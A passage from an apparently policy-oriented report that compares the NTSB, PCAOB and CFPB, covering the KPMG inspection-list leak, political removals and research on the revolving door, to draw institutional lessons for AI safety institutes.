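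The NTSB also has the advantage that everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, and people expect a report. An AI institute can test an unreleased model without the public ever learning of it, so an order to stop publishing, like the one the US center received in 2026, causes much less of an outcry than it would at the NTSB.

The law also makes it awkward to ignore the board. Nobody has to accept its recommendations, but the transportation secretary must reply to each one in writing within 90 days, say whether the department will adopt it, and publicly give reasons for any refusal. No official in Britain or the United States has a similar duty to answer an AI institute's findings. Parliament or Congress could create such a duty without turning the institute into a regulator.

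Elias reports that the board had issued almost 12,000 recommendations by April 2002, and that by the board's own count about 82% had led to acceptable improvements. In more recent statements, the board has also put the share at around four in five.

That is an impressive rate for a body that can only advise, but the board decides which responses are acceptable. It can also raise the rate by asking for less. Elias says its staff had begun working more closely with the department's agencies on draft recommendations so that the agencies could adopt them sooner. Working together is sensible if it removes impractical demands, but it could also discourage the board from asking for expensive changes. The rate also counts a new warning label the same as a redesigned fuel tank, and doesn't show how long either took.

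### Recommendations that waited for years

Some of the board's most important recommendations took more than a decade to be adopted. After a 1969 crash in Connecticut, the board first called for automatic systems that stop trains before they collide. Congress required them in 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railroads finished installing them in 2020. Five months after the TWA explosion, the board asked the FAA to reduce flammable vapor in fuel tanks. The FAA issued its main rule on this in 2008, almost 12 years later.

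Runway collisions were another long-standing concern. The board's chairman, Jim Hall, told Congress that 322 runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway, occurred in 1999 (Hall, 2000, *Testimony of Jim Hall, Chairman*). He complained that the FAA still hadn't dealt with the danger properly after nearly a decade and six leaders.

A regulator can delay without being negligent. The board can recommend whatever would improve safety, while the FAA has to consider whether it is feasible and worth the cost. A regulator that accepted every recommendation would probably spend money on small risks when that money could save more lives elsewhere. But the cases of the train systems and the fuel tanks suggest that a good investigation often isn't enough, and change may have to wait for another disaster or for Congress.

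The board's output has also varied. News21, a student reporting project, found that it issued 268 recommendations in 2000 and 175 in 2001. Some former members attributed the decline in its work partly to the enormous TWA and EgyptAir investigations. Three of them, two Democrats and a Republican, also said that Ellen Engleman Conners, who chaired the board from 2003 to 2005 after running an office in the Department of Transportation, had discouraged investigations. Her leadership can't explain the fall in 2001, two years before she became chair. But the complaint shows how a leader might weaken an investigative body by having it investigate less, which outsiders would find harder to detect than an altered report.

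### The dismissal of Alvin Brown

In May 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the board's Democratic vice chair. Members had the same legal protection from dismissal as nuclear commissioners, and Brown sued, arguing that Trump had broken the law. The Supreme Court's later decision in Trump v. Slaughter, about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, has left that argument very weak. Brown's best remaining argument is probably that the board mostly investigates and recommends, so it exercises much less of the president's power than a commission that enforces the law.

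Since the dismissal, the board has faulted the FAA over the Alaska Airlines door plug and the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*. These findings are good evidence that the staff and remaining members still felt free to criticize the government, although an administration can blame its predecessors for old failures at the FAA. A report that held the president's own appointees responsible for a crash would be a harder test of that freedom. If a president replaced enough members to control the vote on the cause, the factual reports would still be in the docket, where anyone could compare them with the members' conclusion.

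## The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Like the AI safety institutes, it started work within months and recruited heavily from the industry it oversees, but unlike them, it has a statute that prevents firms from refusing inspection.

### How auditors' self-regulation failed

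Until 2002, American auditors mostly regulated themselves. After a run of bribery scandals and bankruptcies in the 1970s, their professional association set up peer review as an alternative to new legislation. Accounting firms hired other firms to check their procedures, and a part-time Public Oversight Board monitored the system on the public's behalf. A former chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, warned in 1978 that people would see this as "mutual back scratching".

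In 25 years, peer review never produced an adverse or even a qualified report on a major firm, according to *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a speech by a PCAOB member. Arthur Andersen passed its review even after its client Enron, an energy company, admitted to accounting errors. Reviewers tended to accept a firm's claim that a fault was isolated, and they knew that other firms would soon be reviewing them.

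The Public Oversight Board could do little about this. Its last chairman, Charles Bowsher, told the Senate in 2002 that the firms controlled its funding and had once cut it off to restrict the board's work. The profession's disciplinary investigators couldn't compel anyone to testify, and they put cases on hold while lawsuits continued. In January 2002, after the SEC had privately negotiated a new scheme with the firms, the board voted to close itself down. Its members believed they could no longer oversee the profession and that it "would mislead the public to appear to do so". An AI institute that had lost most of its access to new models might also have to consider closing.

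In May, GAO's *Accounting Profession* (2002) called the self-regulatory system broken and recommended a new body. The next month, the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to an enormous accounting fraud. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously, and it became law on 30 July.

### From four employees to the first inspections

The new board's first chair resigned before the board opened. On 25 October 2002 the SEC voted three to two to appoint William Webster, a former director of the FBI. Reports then emerged that the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, had not told the other commissioners about Webster's role at a small company with financial problems. Pitt resigned, and Webster followed on 12 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Webster Resigns Accounting Board Post*. Webster still led the board's organizing meeting the next day.

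The board opened on 6 January 2003 with four members and four staff, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*. It wanted to inspect the four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, that year. George Diacont, who had a few months to hire inspectors and design the program, said, "They are asking me to build a plane while I am flying it." He hired three former partners of the biggest firms to plan the first inspections. Other early staff came from the SEC and from accounting firms of every kind, and one consultant compared the culture to the Foreign Legion.

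These inspections ran from June to December 2003 and needed the firms' consent, according to the PCAOB's *Board Releases Reports on 2003 Limited Inspections of Big Four Accounting Firms*. Registration, which gives the board authority over a firm, became compulsory only that October. For a few months the board therefore depended on voluntary access, as the British and American AI institutes do now. But the firms had little to gain by refusing, because they knew full inspections would begin in 2004 with or without their consent.

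### Pay, staff and powers

Congress made the board a private non-profit corporation, partly so that it could pay more than the government does. Until 2026 the chair earned $672,676 and the other members $546,891, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the 2026 budget sets aside $272.9 million for personnel. That is about $325,000 for each of the 817 to 864 employees, presumably including benefits.

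High pay helped the board hire people who knew the work. *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that in November 2019 more than 340 board employees had LinkedIn profiles showing earlier jobs at one of the four largest firms. That was over 40% of a budgeted staff of 838. More than 160 former board employees were working for the four firms. Among current employees who had moved directly in either direction, half had taken two months or less between jobs. The counts are probably too low, because not everyone uses LinkedIn.

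The board gets its money mainly from an annual levy on listed companies and brokers. The SEC has to approve the budget, but the audit firms can't cut off the board's funding, as they did to the Public Oversight Board.

The board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It chooses a sample of audits using confidential criteria and tells the firm which ones shortly before the inspection. Inspectors then review the working papers and question the auditors. Secrecy matters because a firm with early warning could improve its papers before the inspectors saw them.

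### Inspectors who took the list with them

KPMG had good reason to want early warning of inspections. Inspectors found deficiencies in 34% of the KPMG audits they examined in 2012, 46% in 2013 and 54% in 2014, according to Going Concern, an accounting news site. The board looks for risky audits to inspect, so these rates are a poor guide to a typical KPMG audit. A deficiency means the auditors gathered too little evidence, but the company's accounts may still have been correct.

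In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had been inspecting the firm for the board, and his pay rose from about $240,000 to $525,000. Before leaving the board, he copied confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year. He started at KPMG on 4 May. He later testified that on 5 May David Middendorf, who ran KPMG's national office, told him to remember where his paycheck came from. Middendorf denied applying pressure. Within days of starting, Sweet had given the list to Thomas Whittle, the partner in charge of dealing with inspections.

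The 2015 list came too late for KPMG to change most of the files, but the firm got the 2016 list while some files were still open. On 28 March, Jeffrey Wada, an inspector whom the board had just passed over for promotion, called Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had joined KPMG. He read out the names of 13 clients whose audits the board would inspect. At the time, auditors had 45 days after issuing a report to finish assembling their papers. KPMG managers used that time to review the files of seven banks on the list, and told the audit teams that the work was routine. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) gives this account, and KPMG admitted the facts in it.

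In February 2017 Wada supplied a list of 47 audits. This time, Sweet's warning made one KPMG partner suspect that the firm had confidential information. The partner reported it, and KPMG informed the board, whose own controls had missed the leak for almost two years.

Sweet's testimony also suggests that the prospect of a job affected inspections. Holder, while still an inspector, asked whether to record a possible problem with a KPMG audit. Sweet advised against it, and Holder agreed. Another inspector sent Sweet a résumé and then, by Sweet's account, treated the firm leniently. Sweet was cooperating with prosecutors and had reason to please them, but KPMG did hire Holder, and Wada did send a résumé while supplying the lists.

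The board's ethics code barred people who left from practicing before it for a year, but didn't stop Sweet from joining the KPMG group that prepared for inspections. Whittle testified that he told Sweet a former inspector is most valuable on the first day, because the board's people and concerns change. This is a good argument for making officials wait before they take any job at a firm they have inspected. An AI institute has similar secrets to protect, since a departing tester could tell a developer which questions the institute will ask its next model.

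### What early warning did to the results

KPMG's auditors had often drawn criticism for how they checked banks' reserves against bad loans. In the 2016 inspections they received no comments on the general part of those reserves, and the board cited two of the secretly reviewed audits as examples of good work. Whittle worried that without a list the next year, the deficiencies would return and be hard to explain.

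After learning of the leak, the board inspected ten other bank audits in place of the compromised ones and found deficiencies in the auditing of loan-loss reserves in six. The two sets of banks may have differed in other ways, but the gap in results is large enough to suggest that early warning had hidden a widespread weakness. During the secret reviews, KPMG staff sometimes did audit work that they should have done the first time, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Former KPMG Executive Sentenced For Scheme To Steal Confidential PCAOB Information*). But they did it only for audits they knew the board would inspect.

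### A penalty that lasted and convictions that did not

Prosecutors and the SEC charged six people in January 2018. Sweet, Holder, Whittle and another KPMG partner, David Britt, pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in March 2019, and the judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. That June, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered cheating by KPMG's auditors on training exams, some of which they had to take because of an earlier SEC case.

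All six convictions were eventually thrown out. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans are not "property" under the wire-fraud law. The government conceded that its case against Middendorf and Wada depended on treating the inspection lists as property, and dropped the charges. By March 2024, as Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reported, judges had also thrown out the convictions of the four who had pleaded guilty, including Holder, who had already served eight months in prison.

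The reversals show that a general fraud law may not protect a regulator's inspection plans, though the courts did not find that the leak never happened. A government that wants to punish such leaks would do better to forbid them explicitly. In 2022 the board itself fined KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for poor supervision. The fine was its largest on an individual in a settled case, but less than a fifth of what KPMG had offered Sweet.

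### Did recruits from the firms go easy on them?

POGO sees the leak as one example of how close the board was to the big firms. It points out that the board rarely disciplined them and kept many of the auditing rules the profession had written for itself. Jay Hanson, a board member who had spent three decades at a smaller accounting firm, met KPMG's leaders privately to prepare them for meetings with the full board. Middendorf said Hanson handed over draft agendas. Hanson recalled using a personal draft at one meeting. He generally didn't tell most other board members about these contacts.

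The board's inspectors, many of them former employees of the big firms, found fault with about half of the KPMG audits they examined in 2014. KPMG would have had little need for stolen lists if the inspectors had been lenient. Peer reviewers, who still worked for accounting firms, had given every major firm a passing report for 25 years. Both groups had worked in auditing, so the difference in their findings probably had more to do with who employed them and whether their own firm would be reviewed next. Hiring from industry seems to have given the board competent inspectors, but the leak came from people who had left for KPMG or hoped to work there.

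It is harder to tell whether inspections made audits better. KPMG's deficiency rate was 22% in 2010 and 37% in 2018, but inspectors may have become stricter or chosen riskier audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors faced inspection with those whose auditors did not, because some countries refused to admit the board's inspectors. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways, and auditors may have given the extra warnings partly to protect themselves, but self-protection does not as easily explain the fewer signs of manipulation.

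*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compared American companies before and after the new regime reached them. The timing depended on each company's auditor and financial year, which helps separate the effect of inspections from other changes in the market. Investors reacted more strongly to earnings announcements once the regime applied, which suggests they trusted the figures more. Their trust could have been misplaced, but together the two studies make a fairly good case that compulsory inspections helped.

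### A board that changes with the administration

Congress originally let the SEC remove a board member only for serious failings, such as willfully breaking the law or abusing authority. SEC commissioners were themselves widely assumed to be protected from dismissal by the president. A small accounting firm and a group that favors limited government challenged this arrangement, and in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010) the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that two layers of protection left the president with too little control. The board survived, but the SEC could now dismiss its members at will.

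The SEC has since used that freedom under presidents of both parties. It replaced the whole board in 2017, and in 2021 it removed the chair and began replacing the other members. In July 2025 the chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of Paul Atkins, the SEC's new chairman. In January 2026 the SEC named new people to four of the five seats. Members serve staggered five-year terms, which should prevent wholesale change, but in practice a new administration can expect to choose its own board.

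In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have gone further, abolishing the board and transferring its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian advised in June that the provision didn't qualify for the special procedure that lets budget bills pass by a simple majority, and it was dropped from the bill. The merger was a reasonable idea in one respect, since the SEC already approved the board's rules and budget, but it would have ended the board's separate pay system and probably led some of its experts to leave. The board was harder to abolish than an AI institute because it was protected by statute, but this time it survived because of a Senate rule about budget bills.

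The board's history is relevant to proposals for a private AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the securities industry's own regulator. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that such a body would either exercise public power with too little supervision or gradually become a federal agency. The PCAOB is legally private, but the SEC chooses its members, approves its budget and can restrict what it does.

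### Lower pay and new priorities in 2026

The 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. It cuts the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%, to about $323,000 and $317,000, and reduces the planned headcount from 864 to 817. Atkins said the pay cuts bring the board closer to "the ethos of public service". Members' previous salaries were hard to defend politically, and the new ones are still high. The budget also lowers pay for the most senior staff, which is a greater risk to expertise because an experienced inspector can easily find work at an audit firm. Barbara Vanich, the chief auditor, left in July after 17 years (Hagy, *PCAOB chief auditor to depart*, 2026), though there is no sign that pay was the reason.

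The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young before retiring in 2019. He wants inspectors to use firms' own internal assessments to decide which clients and accounts to examine. That could let the board inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). But it would also give firms some influence over which audits are inspected. KPMG's managers had used stolen lists to try to predict those choices. The board would need to keep choosing some audits without relying on the firms' assessments.

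In June the board proposed dropping a 2024 requirement for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by late August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. These changes suggest that the board is easing its oversight of the firms but not abandoning it. *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) reports that in November the board created five specialist units to investigate misconduct. The units belong to an enforcement division whose budget for the year is $4 million smaller.

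## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau oversees American firms that offer mortgages, credit cards and other loans to the public. Congress gave it stronger legal protection than the levy-funded audit regulator ever had, including its own source of money and a director whom the president couldn't dismiss over policy. It opened within a year and soon won large refunds for borrowers. In February 2025, two acting directors stopped nearly all its work with three emails in eight days.

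### Opening within a year

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis, became law on 21 July 2010. It gave the new bureau many powers that seven federal agencies had shared, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The bank regulators among them had mostly treated consumer protection as secondary.

The Treasury was responsible for setting up the bureau. Elizabeth Warren, a Harvard law professor who had proposed such an agency in 2007, led the work from September. Obama made her a special adviser, a post that didn't need the Senate's approval. The team could draw on the Federal Reserve's money from the start, so it didn't have to wait for Congress to approve a budget.

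Bank examiners came over from the older agencies, and Warren recruited widely for the senior jobs. Raj Date had worked at Capital One and Deutsche Bank, Steve Antonakes had been the Massachusetts banking commissioner, and Gail Hillebrand came from the advocacy group Consumers Union. Richard Cordray, a former attorney general of Ohio, ran enforcement. A fellowship program later brought in designers and software developers for two years at a time. Because its leaders had such different backgrounds, the bureau was probably less exposed to cultural capture than an agency that hires mostly from the firms it inspects.

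The bureau opened on 21 July 2011 and could supervise the largest banks immediately. But it had no director, so it couldn't use its new powers over firms that aren't banks, such as payday lenders. In May, 44 Republican senators had said they would not confirm any director until Congress replaced the position with a commission and took control of the bureau's budget. Obama appointed Richard Cordray as director during a Senate recess in January 2012, and the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013. A year later, the Supreme Court held that Obama's other recess appointments from the same day were invalid. By then, Cordray had formally ratified the decisions he had made before he was confirmed.

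The bureau had roughly 750 staff at the end of 2011, about 1,000 a year later, 1,300 in late 2013 and more than 1,600 by 2016. It opened quickly but took several years to reach full size.

### Money, a director and compulsory inspections

The Federal Reserve pays for the bureau out of its own earnings. The director decides how much to request, up to a cap originally set at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses and adjusted each year. As a result, the bureau did not have to negotiate its budget with Congress every year and was not tempted to please firms that paid it fees. The act also tied salaries to the Federal Reserve's, which are well above normal civil service pay.

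The director had a five-year term and the same legal protection from dismissal as a nuclear commissioner. Supporters of a single director expected quicker decisions than a commission would make. Having a single director also meant that the party out of power had no representatives in the bureau's leadership.

The bureau could examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets, as well as mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size, without their consent. But Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026) points out that the act sets no minimum number of examinations or investigations. A director therefore had no clear duty to use the power to compel firms to cooperate.

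### Evidence of competence

In its first enforcement case, in July 2012, the bureau got Capital One to refund $140 million to about two million customers whom its call centers had misled into buying extras with their credit cards. By 2017 the bureau counted about $12 billion in relief for 29 million people. The total includes cancelled debts, some of which borrowers would never have paid.

The bureau's best-known case is weaker evidence that it can find problems on its own. In 2016 it fined Wells Fargo $100 million because employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. The Los Angeles Times had reported on the bank's sales practices in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles had sued the bank in 2015.

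The complaint system is more impressive. The bureau began taking credit card complaints on its first day and opened a public database in 2012. It sends most complaints to the company and records the response, so its examiners learn about a bank from people outside the bank. The FAA had no comparable source on the 737 MAX's software before the first crash. The bureau received about 897,000 complaints in June 2026, though some may lack merit.

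Management was less successful. In 2014 the bureau found that its managers had given white employees higher performance ratings than Black and Hispanic colleagues. It dropped the rating system and compensated staff who had lost pay. The inspector general later recommended that the bureau improve how it trained examiners and monitored banks between inspections. These faults are ordinary in an organization that grew so fast, and they did not prevent the bureau from bringing difficult cases.

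### Two rulings on the bureau's independence

Before any court had weakened the bureau's protections, a change of leadership gave the first sign that they depended on a sympathetic director. The law protected the bureau's funding from Congress but let the bureau's own head refuse it. Cordray resigned in November 2017, and President Donald Trump made Mick Mulvaney, the White House budget director, acting head. Mulvaney froze hiring and, in January 2018, asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the next quarter, using the bureau's reserves instead.

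In 2020 a California law firm that the bureau was investigating persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down the limits on removing the bureau's director. The court ruled five to four in Seila Law v. CFPB that the Constitution did not allow a single official with so much power to be outside the president's control. Presidents of both parties then used the ruling to remove directors. Kathy Kraninger, Trump's appointee, resigned at President Joe Biden's request in January 2021, and Trump dismissed the next director, Rohit Chopra, four years later. Without the ruling, Chopra could have argued for staying until October 2026.

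Payday lenders' trade groups argued that Congress had to approve the bureau's funding each year, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven to two in May 2024. Nine months later, an acting director again declined to request any money from the Federal Reserve.

### Three emails in eight days

On 3 February 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the acting director, ordered staff to stop enforcement work unless the law required it. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, replaced him on 7 February. Vought stopped supervision on 8 February, and on 10 February he stopped all work except urgent tasks approved in writing.

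The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that staff paused 274 examinations, 189 reviews of firms between examinations, and 80 investigations. In one two-week pay period, they recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave, equivalent to about 1,447 full-time employees on leave for the whole period. The bureau also dismissed all 182 of its probationary and fixed-term employees. It told the probationary staff that their abilities didn't fit its needs, but the inspector general found no performance problems among the 182.

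Vought's team also tried to cancel nearly all of the bureau's 525 contracts. One of them supported the complaint database, and complaints did not reach companies from 11 to 27 February. Staff were under orders not to work, so they didn't notice until they returned on 3 March. The interruption contributed to a backlog of about 16,400 complaints that employees had to sort by hand. Congress had specifically required the complaint system, so even an acting director who wanted a much smaller bureau had reason to restore it.

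### The courts saved jobs but not inspections

The employees' union sued on 9 February 2025, and within days a court barred most dismissals and the destruction of records. In late March a judge ordered the bureau to reinstate the dismissed staff. An appeals court then allowed layoffs if managers first assessed which employees the bureau needed for its legal duties.

Six days after that ruling, the bureau sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 of its 1,623 employees. Three of its lawyers had concluded that 207 people could do everything the law required, including 50 in supervision, down from 453. The judge suspended the layoffs the next day. An appeals panel sided with the administration in August 2025, but the full court set that decision aside in December and agreed to hear the case itself.

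In March 2026 the administration proposed a smaller cut that would remove 618 people and keep 556. On 19 June the appeals court blocked the administration from carrying out this plan immediately and sent the matter back to the trial judge, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026).

The administration failed to carry out any of its mass layoffs, but the bureau shrank anyway. GAO's audit *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that 679 people, nearly 40% of the staff, retired or left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026. That left a little over 1,000. GAO describes the proposed cut as 1,152 posts, apparently because it counts from the January 2025 workforce and so includes people who had already left.

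The remaining employees have done much less of the bureau's central work. The bureau completed 200 examinations in 2024. For 2026 its leaders approved 64, none due to start before May, and examiners must first read each firm a "humility pledge". Spending on employee travel fell from about $500,000 a month to about $2,500, which is consistent with employees making almost no visits to firms. By January 2026 the bureau hadn't restarted the program that qualifies new examiners, so it was also losing some of its future expertise.

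GAO found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The bureau had started one new enforcement case under its new priorities, whereas it used to start between eight and 56 a year. It told GAO that it wanted to reduce the burden on firms and respect the limits of its authority, but it didn't answer questions about trends in supervision.

The bureau first resumed mostly the work that the act explicitly required. Complaint handling, financial education and research restarted in March 2025, after the bureau's chief legal officer told staff to do what the law required. The act requires a complaints telephone line, website and database, but lets the director decide how many banks to inspect. Judges could enforce a duty to keep a complaints unit much more easily than a general purpose of protecting borrowers. If Congress gives the US center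 for AI testing the statute it lacks, specific duties to test models and publish results may protect the center's work better than a general mission would.

### Half the money

Congress cut the bureau's funding cap from 12% to 6.5%, or from about $820 million a year to about $450 million, in a tax and spending law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. No court has undone the cut. The Senate's parliamentarian had objected to an earlier version that reduced the cap to zero, but the smaller cut stayed in the bill.

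The bureau spent $549.6 million in the 13 months to January 2026, or about $507 million a year. It could hardly return to its old size under the new cap, however the staffing case is decided. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO Details CFPB Reorganization Funding Cuts and Litigation* (2026) calls the cut "a durable constraint".

The administration also tried to end the bureau's funding. Its lawyers argued that the Federal Reserve could pay the bureau only out of profits, and the Federal Reserve had been losing money since 2022. On 28 September 2026 a federal judge ruled that the attempt was unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). Two other judges had reached similar conclusions. The courts have protected the bureau's right to request money, but Congress has nearly halved the amount it can receive.

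### Waiting for a director

In June 2026 Trump nominated Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who had been the bureau's deputy director during Trump's first term. Sweet (2026) wrote in *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency's next permanent* that Johnson would inherit a bureau that had "largely been inoperable". At his confirmation hearing, Johnson said he had an "open mind" about how many staff the bureau needed (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*).

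The Senate Banking Committee approved Johnson by 13 votes to 11 on 17 September, on party lines. Democrats objected that he was too close to the industry, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). The full Senate seems not to have voted by 7 December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, published a letter urging confirmation, *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026). The staffing case is on hold until two days after the Senate confirms a director, or until 4 January 2027 if it hasn't confirmed one by then. Democrats take control of the Senate that month, so a delay could make any Trump nominee harder to confirm.

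### Did its independence make it vulnerable?

Republican critics say the bureau was unaccountable from the start. A single director could write rules for a huge industry, Congress couldn't use the budget to object, and the president couldn't replace the director over a disagreement. In July 2026 Vought told a House committee that the agency shouldn't "exist in its current form" and asked for tighter limits on its funding and authority, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*. On this view, the protections reduced Republican support for the bureau because the party had no members inside it and no role in setting its budget.

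Hostility to the bureau began before it had enforced anything. Only three Republican senators voted for the Dodd-Frank Act, and before the bureau opened, 44 had refused to confirm a director. The bureau's defenders think it made enemies by being effective, which can't explain that early hostility but may explain some later opposition. A firm under investigation brought one of the two Supreme Court cases, and lenders challenging a rule on payday loans brought the other.

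A bipartisan commission might have won more Republican support, and its members might have objected to a complete shutdown. But the president could still have moved against it, as he did in 2025 when he dismissed Democratic members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board. Enforcement alone isn't enough to provoke this kind of attack. The Securities and Exchange Commission also fines powerful firms, and nobody has sent layoff notices to 87% of its staff. But that agency is much older, and many investors and companies want it to work well, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the difference in structure matters.

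The critics' argument about accountability has become stronger in one respect since their own party took power. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's curious resurgence* (Reiter, 2026) describes Vought using the bureau to carry out conservative policies, including closer supervision of small lenders that serve low-income communities and a rule that makes it harder for immigrants to get loans. A spokesperson said that Vought was bringing the agency back within the law after the "thuggery" of earlier administrations. Having a single director was supposed to protect the bureau from politics, but it let each administration quickly change what the bureau did once it could choose the director.

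## What research finds about officials who come from industry or leave for it

Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee opposed Brian Johnson's nomination because they expected an executive from Capital One to go easy on banks. Researchers have tested such expectations by matching officials' careers with their decisions in office. Most of this research covers officials who left government for industry. Less of it covers officials who came from industry, although that is the more immediate worry about AI safety institutes.

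### Two opposite predictions

An official who hopes for a job in industry may be lenient towards firms that could offer one, even without an explicit deal, because both sides can see what the other wants. But firms also pay for skill. In two economic models from 1995, one by Che and one by Salant, officials who want industry jobs master the rules and enforce them strictly, because this builds their expertise and shows it to future employers. Which prediction is right should depend on whether firms hire former officials for their expertise or their influence.

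The second prediction isn't wholly reassuring, because an official who profits from expertise has a reason to prefer complicated rules, which make that expertise worth more.

### Officials who left for industry

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tested the two predictions by tracing 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. Of these lawyers, 31% later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

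The lawyers who left for law firms were on average no softer than the others, and those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC were tougher. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such defense work, rather than one in the middle of the range, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. On some measures, though, enforcement was weaker among lawyers bound for these specialized firms if they worked in Washington or if the firm had many former SEC lawyers. The researchers also couldn't see investigations that ended without charges, where a favor would be easiest to hide.

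Evidence from bank supervisors' careers supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 career histories from a professional networking site. They found that more supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer should have left. But the study compares states and years, not individuals, so it can't show whether the people who left had been strict themselves. Lucca and colleagues call this part of their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent".

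The best evidence of favoritism comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann matched more than a million patent applications with the examiners who decided them and the firms, mostly law firms, that filed them. Examiners who later left for one of these firms had granted it 12.6% to 17.6% more patents. They had also granted 6.2% to 11% more to other firms in their future employer's ZIP code, where they might easily have applied for a job.

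The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each specialty, so these examiners probably didn't just get easier ones. Their favoritism was also stronger in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also favored firms near their old universities, and they often ended up working in those areas. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. The favored patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

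In a much-reported study, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad followed 55 reviewers of blood and cancer drugs at the Food and Drug Administration. Of the 26 who left, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. The study tests neither prediction, because it didn't examine whether these reviewers had been more lenient than their colleagues. Bien and Prasad found no impropriety, as The Scientist's *Q&A* notes.

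All these studies identify ambitious officials by what they did afterwards. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) detects the ambition while people still work for the government. For a year after leaving, senior federal employees may not contact their old agency to influence it, but only if their basic pay had reached a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Payroll records covering 22 million people show suspicious clusters of salaries just below the threshold. The researchers later estimated in ProMarket that 49% of the staff in 33 agencies responded to the threshold and gave up an average of $6,400 to stay under it. The 2023 draft estimated 31% and $11,000, so the numbers depend a good deal on the method.

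The agencies with these clusters issued fewer and less burdensome rules, but they differ from other agencies in many ways. A change at the SEC provides better evidence. When the ban began to apply there in 2014, the SEC's attorneys above the threshold, whose outside job prospects had just got worse, stepped up enforcement. This result is hard to reconcile with what deHaan and colleagues found at the same agency, although the two studies cover different years and different kinds of work. However, newer research by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang supports the idea that officials bound for industry try to build their competence and reputation.

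### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is probably how much one official can do for one firm. A patent examiner decides almost alone, because busy supervisors mostly approve junior examiners' work without a close look. Each grant benefits a single applicant. An SEC trial lawyer joins a case after the agency has chosen a defendant, so the lawyer has less room to do a firm a favor.

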